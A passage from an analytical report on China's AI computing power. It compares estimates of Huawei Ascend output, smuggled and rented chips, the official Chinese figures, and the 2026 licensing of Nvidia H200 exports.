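| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column shows each count multiplied by 0.51 H100e for both versions of the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C. The total is 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's 880,000. Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the units but more than 40 per cent of the computing power, because the 910C still has the highest rated computing power of any Huawei chip.

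Half of the units are 950PRs, so the total depends heavily on what kind of memory they use. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and says it is its own form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. The evidence is its low speed of 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C, and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) points out that Huawei has not named a source for the memory it ships as HBM, and that no Chinese manufacturer yet produces HBM in volume. If Epoch AI is wrong about the 950PR, many more of the 1.5 million chips could depend on foreign suppliers.

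The estimates for the 950PR and for the whole Ascend line match reported plans. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, also cites a target of about 750,000 950PRs for the year, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. These plans give the estimates some support, but they don't show that Huawei met its targets.

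The 950DT figures look optimistic. CFi.CN reports that volume supply will not begin until the end of 2026 or early 2027, and that production capacity, rather than demand, limits supply. CXMT has also been slow to produce the memory. In June 2026, it had not yet placed orders for mass production of HBM3, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. TrendForce reported that by September CXMT had started making the more advanced HBM3E, but only on a small scale. If all 320,000 950DTs slipped into 2027, Huawei's output for 2026 would fall to about 720,000 H100e.

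Rising prices also suggest a shortage, since chips normally get cheaper as they age. TrendForce reports that the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000, and that of a 950PR card from about 60,000 to more than 80,000. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, according to Stan.

### Why other estimates are lower

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. McGuire also cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000.

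The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. A forecast of what China can manufacture might leave out chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC dies and Samsung memory, but McGuire reports the department's lower figure without a method. Patel and colleagues dismissed that figure because SMIC had the capacity to make far more dies. That argument isn't enough by itself, since dies weren't the scarce part. Foreign memory makes 800,000 chips possible, and Samsung's large shipments are better evidence against the lower figure than SMIC's capacity.

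McGuire describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as an aggressive case, twice the highest public estimate. McGuire also attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis. But Patel and colleagues had published their figure of 805,000 three months earlier. The 200,000 to 300,000 range is close to their forecast for 2026, so McGuire may have applied it to the wrong year.

For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They concluded that China would make fewer Ascends than in 2025. Epoch AI's total for Huawei is five or six times higher, but the two sources agree on what domestic HBM can support. Epoch AI's figure for that part is 240,000 chips. The other 1.26 million come from sources that the earlier forecast left out:

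- Chips without HBM account for 750,000, or about 60 per cent of the gap. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale.
- Leftover foreign memory accounts for 430,000, or about a third. They had expected it to be gone.
- Memory smuggled in 2026 accounts for 80,000, or 6 per cent. Their forecast assumed none.

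The estimates of domestic HBM agree partly by coincidence. Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT with four stacks, so its 240,000 chips need only about 1.2 million stacks, even if a fifth fail in packaging. With 2 million stacks, Huawei could make about 400,000 of these chips. Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT's capacity rises gradually through the year and that a chip is finished five months after work on its memory begins. Together, these two timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

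Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, gives a 2026 figure of about 40,000 B300-equivalents, or 100,000 H100e. This covers only Ascends that Huawei can produce inside China, and is about a ninth of Epoch AI's 880,000. The closest match in Epoch AI's model is the 240,000 chips with domestic HBM, worth about 48,000 B300-equivalents. Grunewald has also said that domestic Ascends would provide about a quarter of the 320,000 B300-equivalents China was likely to acquire that year, or 80,000. With either figure, most of the gap between Grunewald and Epoch AI comes from which chips they count.

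### After the reserve runs out

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the last of the memory reserve in 2026. After that, Huawei can't match the 430,000 910Cs in that year's estimate unless China can make or smuggle enough memory.

CXMT's expansion determines how quickly that could happen. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate how many of the wafers CXMT starts each month are for HBM:

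| Date | Wafers per month for HBM |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5,000 |
| End of 2026 | 30,000 |
| End of 2027 | 55,000 |
| End of 2028 | 100,000 |

CXMT had capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach roughly 350,000 by the end of 2026, so it has plenty it could convert to high-bandwidth memory. But ordinary memory has become extremely profitable, which gives CXMT less reason to switch, and Wang and colleagues expect it to do so partly because of government pressure.

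If capacity grows steadily between these dates, the chips Huawei finishes in 2027 will use nearly four times as many HBM wafers as those it finished in 2026. Huawei has to share the memory with other designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75 to 70 per cent. On those figures, domestic HBM would be enough for roughly 800,000 950DTs in 2027, or about 400,000 H100e.

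That is about 280,000 more than in 2026, not quite enough to replace the 910Cs, which were worth about 330,000. If Huawei also made as many 950PRs as in 2026 and smuggling stayed the same, its total would be about 820,000 H100e, down from 880,000 the year before. If it dropped the 950PR, output would fall by half. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no other chips with such slow memory, although Epoch AI notes that a shortage could change that.

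Huawei's next generation of chips could make the memory shortage worse. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has moved the training version of its Ascend 960, the 960DT, forward by three quarters, while admitting that supply can't keep up with demand. According to CFi.CN, the 960DT has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT and 288 gigabytes of memory. That is three times the 950DT's 96 gigabytes, so each gigabyte would support a third less computing power, and the same 2027 memory supply would yield only about 270,000 H100e. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which suggests that it doesn't expect Chinese suppliers to fill the gap soon.

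McGuire's forecasts for 2027 are much higher, at 2 million Ascend 950s in the median case and 4 million in the aggressive one. They extrapolate from the growth in reported production, without an estimate of where the memory would come from. Making even 2 million would require more than twice the domestic HBM that CXMT's expansion seems likely to provide, unless most of the chips used slower memory.

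Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support production of just under 1 million H100e a year by 2028. Huawei would then be making about as much computing power as in 2026, but without foreign memory.

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100e, more than ten times the 2028 figure. It assumes that by the end of 2030 China can start 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM, which would be more than five times the HBM capacity expected at the end of 2028. The rest of the increase comes from a future chip, the Ascend 980, which Epoch AI assumes will have about three times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as the 960. Huawei has not published the 980's specifications. The case also requires SMIC to make enough logic dies to match all the memory. Other forecasts put China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would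 lower the result to about 8 to 13 million H100e. Epoch AI treats the case as a rough scenario rather than a forecast.

### Rated and real performance

All these conversions use the manufacturer's stated speed. Huawei rates the 910C at about 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 76 per cent of an H100's speed, but in DeepSeek's tests the chip reached about 60 per cent of an H100's performance.

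How that result affects the conversion depends on whether DeepSeek compared the 910C with the H100's rated speed or with the speed it reaches in practice. Epoch AI took 60 per cent of the H100's rated 989 trillion operations per second, which gives 593 trillion, or about 80 per cent of the 910C's own rating. However, the H100 reaches only 700 to 750 trillion in practice. If DeepSeek measured both chips, the 910C reached about 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60 per cent of its rating. This seems the more natural reading of a comparison between two chips.

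If each 910C equals 0.60 H100e, the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would total 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. Also applying the same reduction to the 910B would lower the whole domestic stock from 904,000 H100e to about 750,000.

Software can widen the gap. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are newer than Nvidia's, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete a training run.

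H100e may understate how useful Huawei's chips are for inference, as it does for Nvidia's H20. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, at 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI's 2028 estimate for Ascends with domestic HBM equals 2.8 million H100s by memory speed, nearly three times the figure by arithmetic speed. Chinese companies seem to be dividing the work accordingly. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run models on Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

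## Estimates of China's total computing power and how they compare

ChinaTalk estimates that at the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use AI chips with the combined computing power of about 2.8 million H100s. About 1.8 million of that was in mainland China, and half of the 1.8 million came from foreign chips now under US export controls. They rented the other million from data centres abroad, so it isn't part of the stockpile.

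Other published figures range from about 1.1 million to more than 5 million H100e. Much of the spread comes from which chips each figure covers.

### The supply-side sum

ChinaTalk added four separate estimates.

| Source of computing power | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total | Share of chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | 25% |
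| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% | 50% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% | none |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% | |

Without the rented chips, the total is 1.82 million H100e. Controlled foreign chips provide about 915,000 of that, or 50 per cent. Using Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 663,000 H100e, raises that share to 55 per cent. Smuggled chips alone are then 33 per cent of the computing power in the country, which matches Epoch AI's description of them as roughly a third. Also rating Huawei's chips by DeepSeek's tests instead of Huawei's specifications raises the share of all controlled foreign chips to 60 per cent.

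ChinaTalk's overall range in effect assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4.1 million. ChinaTalk expresses less confidence than either range implies. It says it trusts its number to within an order of magnitude and would be shocked if it were far more accurate than that.

### Chips rented abroad

Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, which gives a Chinese company computing power without any chips entering China. For example, the company can sign a contract with a data centre operator in Malaysia, send its code and data there, and get back a trained model or the model's answers.

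US export controls have mainly governed where a chip goes, so an operator in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to Chinese firms without any hardware entering China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) explains that this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" would have treated such rentals as indirect violations of the export ban, but a notice in May 2025 withdrew it, according to Tom's Hardware. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026) reports that BIS issued an interim rule in November 2026 to restrict remote access.

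A rented chip counts toward the stock if it is inside China, no matter who owns it. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, those servers were smuggled in and count toward the stock.

Estimates of China's computing power can depend heavily on where chips are located. When Nvidia inventoried the sites of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, 50,000 chips were missing, and Epoch AI treated them as possibly smuggled. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since visited more Megaspeed warehouses and says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

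If Nvidia is right, up to 111,000 H100e that might have been in China were actually elsewhere. Epoch AI's model scales up its estimate to account for undetected smuggling, so removing Megaspeed would lower its diversion estimate by more than that, about 180,000 H100e if the detection rate stayed the same.

#### How much Chinese companies rent

Reported deals account for only part of the million that ChinaTalk estimates. The largest in recent coverage is ByteDance's plan to use 36,000 Blackwell chips (90,000 H100e) in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reports that the operator, Aolani Cloud, had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, a small fraction of what the new cluster would cost. ByteDance was also considering using more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

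A smaller ByteDance deal became public through company filings. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the British company Nscale rented the chips, in a Norwegian data centre, to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Yet Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

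Together, these four deals come to about 150,000 H100e, or 15 per cent of ChinaTalk's median for rented chips. Two of them were still plans when journalists reported them. ChinaTalk's median of 1,026,000 H100e comes from another Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each known or suspected cluster a range of sizes. These include clusters for Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and rentals in the United States and Europe. The range for a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, affects the estimate most. ChinaTalk then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

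Little evidence supports that multiplier. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Small rentals are especially easy to miss. Shenzhen University used A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud, and *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that this became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, BIS was still working out how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

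The delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres does not seem to make rented chips unsuitable for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk suggests it does. During training, the chips exchange data mostly with each other, inside one data centre, and the developer in China only needs to send instructions and collect results. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad, which a reader of ChinaTalk's article raised, are a more plausible obstacle.

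### Why the bounds on rented chips are so far apart

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported, while the upper figure is an estimate of all the computing power in the world that a Chinese company could conceivably rent.

To get the upper figure, King started with all the leading AI chips sold since 2022 and removed those that are clearly unavailable:

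| Chips remaining | H100e |
|---|---|
| Sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| After removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| After removing computing power set aside for leading US AI developers | 11 million |
| After breaking down the category of unidentified buyers | 9 million |

Chinese companies could reach 9 million only if they rented every remaining chip, leaving none for banks, universities or other customers. The midpoint of King's range, nearly 5 million, is therefore not a sensible estimate. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

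The lower figure isn't a strict minimum either, because some reported deals are for planned clusters, which add no computing power until they are built. Unreported rentals would push the true number higher. ChinaTalk's median is about 50 per cent above King's lower figure, and its correction for undiscovered rentals could easily explain that gap. The two estimates also draw on much of the same press coverage, so their closeness is weak evidence of how many rentals remain hidden.

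King calculates that even the lower figure for rentals would increase China's computing power by over 60 per cent. That implies a starting total of about 1.1 million H100e, roughly what Chinese companies bought openly from Nvidia and Huawei. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e in the country, and the same rentals would increase that total by 37 per cent.

In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's figures give 52 per cent. Using Epoch AI's median for smuggling and King's lower figure for rentals gives 49 per cent.

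### Working backwards from demand

ChinaTalk also published a demand-side estimate of how many chips Chinese AI companies and their customers would need, based on what they do.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips constantly busy running models | Sum of estimates for each kind of use | 237,000 |
| Chips installed to run models | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million H100e-hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
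| Minimum number installed | Sum of the two previous rows | 558,000 |
| Every chip China has | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

#### Running models

The largest single use is by businesses that build AI models into their own software, at about 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk based this on an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Taking those thresholds as actual use gives about 290 trillion tokens a year. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes 800,000 tokens an hour:

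290 trillion ÷ 800,000 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 41,000 H100e

ChinaTalk then added other American providers, largely by judging how successful each has been compared with OpenAI, and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40 per cent as much as American ones. It estimated Chinese business use at 50,000, with a range of 20,000 to 70,000. The 50,000 figure implies an American total of 125,000, about two-thirds of which comes from the judgements about other providers.

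ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million casual users each use about 1,000 tokens a day, and that serving them takes about 1,000 H100e, which barely affects the total. At the speed assumed for businesses, serving them would take nearly 16,000. Casual questions may go to much smaller models, which would explain some of the difference, but the total still depends strongly on the assumed speeds.

The least certain estimate is 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, and nobody outside the government knows how much of their footage is processed on data centre chips. Recommendation systems for video and shopping apps add 30,000 H100e, although many of these systems run on other kinds of hardware.

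Chips that run models are idle some of the time, for example at night, so companies install more than the average load requires. ChinaTalk assumes these chips are busy 55 per cent of the time, with a plausible range of 40 to 70 per cent.

#### Training

For training, ChinaTalk started from the 2.788 million H800 hours that DeepSeek reported using for its V3 model. It raised this figure by half, to about 4.2 million hours per run, because it thinks Chinese developers understate their computing use. It then estimated how many runs, failed attempts and experiments China's developers carry out in a year, including five major companies, ten mid-sized ones and five organisations linked to the state or military. The total is 298 million hours, equal to about 71 V3 training runs at the raised figure.

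A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so the work would require about 128,000 H100e. But V3 dates from 2024, and some newer models have probably needed more. Unemployment Labs estimates that recent Chinese models each needed 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, or about 2 million to 16 million H100e-hours.

#### From 558,000 to 2.8 million

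ChinaTalk then multiplies this estimate by five, because it assumes that only 20 per cent of China's chips are operating at any moment, with the rest in transit, in newly built clusters, between training runs or in reserve. It considers 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e.

This last step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 H100e already includes chips that are waiting for users and training clusters that are idle for eight months of the year. If 20 per cent is the share of all chips operating at a given moment, ChinaTalk should divide only the computing power actually in use:

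- running models takes 237,000 H100e
- training takes 298 million hours ÷ 8,760, or an average of 34,000 H100e

These add up to 271,000 H100 equivalents. Dividing by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million, about half of the published total, and the range becomes 0.9 to 2.7 million.

The published figure could still be right if the 20 per cent is the share of China's AI chips that are in service. But the other four-fifths would then be in warehouses or unfinished clusters, which is hard to believe when buyers are paying high prices for smuggled chips.

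### Whether the agreement is good evidence

Different people produced ChinaTalk's two estimates and compared results only at the end, so neither result influenced the other. Even so, the match is weak evidence that the estimates are correct. The demand-side result can be anywhere from about 1.9 to 5.6 million, depending on one assumed percentage. If every value of that percentage from 10 to 30 is equally likely, the demand-side result has about a one in five chance of coming within 10 per cent of the supply-side total, even with every other input fixed.

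The two totals may also cover different chips. The supply-side figure includes the million H100e rented abroad. The demand-side estimate counts workloads that could run anywhere, but its final step scales up to every chip China has purchased, including those in transit or in storage. That step doesn't fit rented chips, which Chinese companies don't purchase and have little reason to leave in storage. If the demand-side total describes only chips that China owns, it should be compared with the 1.8 million in the country, and the two estimates differ by a million. Correcting the demand-side estimate for double-counted idle time gives 1.4 million, which is closer, though that could also be chance.

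According to ChinaTalk, the world's use of AI tokens has been growing about fivefold a year. If Chinese demand for running models grew at that rate and the share of chips in operation stayed at 20 per cent, China would need 11 million H100e by the end of 2026, more than half of what the whole world had a year earlier. Chinese companies couldn't buy chips that fast and would use their idle ones first, so the share in operation would have to rise.

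Demand-side estimates are more useful as a minimum. If ChinaTalk's estimates of use are right, China needs at least 558,000 H100e. Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips provide 1.37 million H100e, more than twice that amount, so total demand can't show whether much smuggling took place. Demand for the best chips may not show it either. ChinaTalk expects developers to train on H800s and smuggled Blackwells, but the 116,000 H800s that China bought legally would provide nearly all of the 128,000 H100e it estimates for training.

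### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI's ownership data put Chinese companies' share of the world's total computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Its customs-based data, introduced in October 2026, put China's share at about 10 per cent and the United States' share at 72 per cent.

The ownership data cover only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought openly. By this measure, Chinese companies together have less computing power than any one of the top American cloud companies, and Epoch AI says their share has been falling. Google alone has about 25 per cent.

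The customs-based data count chips in the country where they end up. Epoch AI combines trade records with domestic production figures, so the Chinese share includes chips China makes itself. It can also include smuggled servers that importers declared to Chinese customs.

Smuggling and the smaller Chinese chipmakers are enough to explain the gap:

| Chips included | Added H100e | Cumulative share of world total |
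|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought openly | 1.11 million | 5.6% |
| Smuggled chips, at Epoch AI's median | 0.66 million | 8.9% |
| Chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei | 0.20 million | 9.8% |

With ChinaTalk's lower estimate of smuggling, the final share is 8.7 per cent. The customs data therefore fit Epoch AI's figure somewhat better, but this isn't conclusive. "About 10 per cent" could mean anything from 9 to 11, a range of 400,000 H100e. The customs-based share also covers the period since 2022 and was published in October 2026, so it may include chips delivered in 2026, when the world total was larger. Juniewicz worked on both the smuggling estimate and the customs data, so the two may share some assumptions.

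Neither share includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In Epoch AI's ownership data, a rented chip in Malaysia counts toward the cloud provider's total, and in the customs data it counts toward Malaysia's. ChinaTalk includes rented chips and describes its estimate of 2.8 million H100e as about an eighth of the world's computing power, but that is 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million, which is closer to a seventh.

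### The official Chinese figure

China's National Data Administration, the government's data policy agency, reportedly put the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The figure comes from a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's supply-side article, which links to a speech on the agency's website dated March 2026. The comment doesn't include the numerical precision of these operations, which the conversion depends on.

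| Assumed precision | H100's speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit, without the H100's specialised matrix units | 67 | 24 million |

The official figure of 1,590 exaflops is almost certainly not measured at 32 bits, because that would be more than all the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022. China has used 32-bit precision for other official figures, however. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for all computing capacity in 2025 as 300 exaflops at 32 bits.

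The agency's figure could be for 8-bit computing, but it would then be surprisingly low, because the agency would have missed more than 40 per cent of the 1.37 million H100e that Chinese companies bought legally or made themselves. The 16-bit reading is the most plausible, and its total is 12 per cent below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips in the country.

The estimates agree reasonably well, but this doesn't help much in estimating how many chips were smuggled. The official total is about 240,000 H100e higher than the combined computing power of legal and Chinese-made chips alone. The difference could be smuggled chips that data centres reported to the government, or weaker processors that ChinaTalk doesn't count. Officials may also add up planned capacity or manufacturers' ratings without checking what is running.

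### Counting one data centre at a time

Researchers can also study the data centers that house the chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Powerful AI chips produce a lot of heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can use. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because its buildings had few cooling towers. The four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

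Three of the four appeared to be operating. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed the coloured traces that moving fans leave in satellite pictures. Epoch AI's data centre directory entry, *Huawei Horinger*, puts the operating power capacity at 170 megawatts.

Because the images don't show which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye inferred them from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimate about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with a combined computing power of 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000).

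This is useful evidence that Huawei has deployed chips on a large scale. The campus would hold about 11 per cent of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. But this evidence isn't an independent check on Huawei's sales, because Cottier and Bye used estimates of those sales to decide which chips to assume were there.

Adding up sites like this would be a poor way to estimate the national total. It would take more than 20 campuses of Horinger's size to hold 1.8 million H100e. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, so most of China's chips must be in smaller facilities that are harder to recognise. For similar reasons, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds.

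Satellites are even less useful for counting smuggled chips. A cooling tower looks the same whether the building contains Huawei chips, legally bought H20s or smuggled B200s. A few eight-chip servers in an ordinary data centre would probably not stand out.

### The totals side by side

The range for chips in mainland China adds the ends of ChinaTalk's component intervals, so it is probably too wide.

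| Estimate | Date | Central figure | Range | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply side | End of 2025 | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million | Legal, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips |
| ChinaTalk, without rented chips | End of 2025 | 1.8 million H100e | 1.1–3.0 million | Chips in mainland China |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | Around the end of 2025 | 2.8 million H100e | 1.9–5.6 million | Chips needed for Chinese workloads, with location unclear |
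| ChinaTalk, rented chips | End of 2025 | 1.03 million H100e | 0.6–1.8 million | Chips that Chinese companies use abroad |
| King, rented chips | May 2026, using sales through 2025 | Probably near 0.67 million H100e | 0.67–9 million | Reported rentals at the low end, all rentable chips at the high end |
| Epoch AI, ownership | End of 2025 | Just over 5% of world total | Not given | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought openly by Chinese companies |
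| Epoch AI, customs | Published October 2026 | About 10% of world total | Not given | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones |
| National Data Administration, as reported | End of 2025 | 1,590 exaflops | 0.8 million H100e at 8-bit, 1.6 million at 16-bit | AI computing power in China, with coverage unclear |
| Cottier and Bye | November 2026 | 81,000 H100e | 36,000–141,000 | Operating chips at Huawei's Horinger campus |

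## Licensed H200 chips in 2026 and the stock held in Hong Kong

The US government approved the sale of up to about a million Nvidia H200 chips to Chinese companies in 2026, but only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, according to an estimate by Grunewald. Reuters reported that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not let companies import them in bulk.

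Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than all the foreign AI chips that Chinese companies legally bought through 2025 (463,000 H100e). But they are not part of the mainland stock, and Nvidia's accounts suggest that nobody in China had paid for most of them. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China in November, so many may never reach the mainland.

### The January 2026 rule

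In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of each sale. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so they had to pass through the United States on the way to China for the government to collect its share as a tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

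BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. Until then, its default was to refuse licences for chips this powerful. Under the new rule, it reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
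| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | up to 40,000 | 8,000 | No |

The ceilings are just above the specifications of the MI325X, AMD's closest rival to the H200. The ceiling on memory bandwidth prevents a company from designing a chip that has modest arithmetic performance but extremely fast memory, because such a chip would be very good at running models.

A chip below both ceilings still needs a licence, and the rule adds conditions meant to protect American buyers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes three of them. A company's total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The company must also certify that the exports won't delay US orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.

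### How the volume cap becomes a million chips

The rule doesn't state a maximum number of chips, so IFP calculated one from past sales. It started with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. It assumed that roughly half of these were H200s and that 75 per cent of the H200s went into US data centres:

2.1 million H200s × 75% × 50% = 787,500 H200s for China

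Half of 4.3 million is 2.15 million, which would give about 806,000 H200s, so IFP evidently rounded down. The same method allows about 29,600 MI325Xs, which brings IFP's total to 817,000 chips. IFP then raised the upper limit to about a million in case Nvidia had sold more H200s than IFP assumed or more of them had stayed in the United States.

The cap would reach a million only if one of these assumptions were fairly far off. With 2.1 million H200s, the US share would have to be 92 per cent, and if that share stayed at 75 per cent, H200s would have to make up 60 per cent of the 4.3 million chips. The split between the two models is the weaker assumption, because Nvidia doesn't publish it. Every ten percentage points added to the H200's share raises the cap by about 160,000 chips.

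The cap can rise, since it depends on all US shipments up to the date of the licence application. But American customers now mostly buy newer chips. Nvidia sold 23,000 H100s and H200s worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, down from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Even if all 23,000 were H200s, the cap for China would have risen by fewer than 9,000.

The other two conditions could be stricter than the cap. An H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 contains eight of the same type, so if memory is the bottleneck, making 100,000 H200s prevents Nvidia from making 75,000 B200s. IFP concludes that new H200 production would almost certainly take capacity from US customers, but found only weak evidence that selling existing inventory would. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more by early March 2026. On a strict reading of the rule,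 only the first 700,000 were clearly eligible.

IFP also calculates that a million H200s would provide about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026, which implies domestic production of about 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100e from Huawei alone, mainly because it counts chips that use stockpiled foreign memory or no HBM. By that estimate, a million H200s would roughly match Huawei's output for the year.

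### From a million approved to 40,000 delivered

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, so a lack of demand did not limit sales. By May, the US government had approved 10 buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Financial Times reported in August that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If all 10 bought the maximum, the total would be a million chips, which is above IFP's central estimate of the cap, so the last buyers to apply might not have received their full allowance.

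Beijing then imposed a much lower limit. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, must approve each purchase. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited quantities, and that the total might be fewer than 200,000 chips.

| Stage | Date | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies | January 2026 | over 2 million |
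| Allowed under the US volume cap, by IFP's estimate | March 2026 | 787,500 to about 1 million |
| Approved by the United States for 10 buyers | reported May to August 2026 | up to 1 million |
| Acceptable to Beijing | July 2026 | reportedly under 200,000 |
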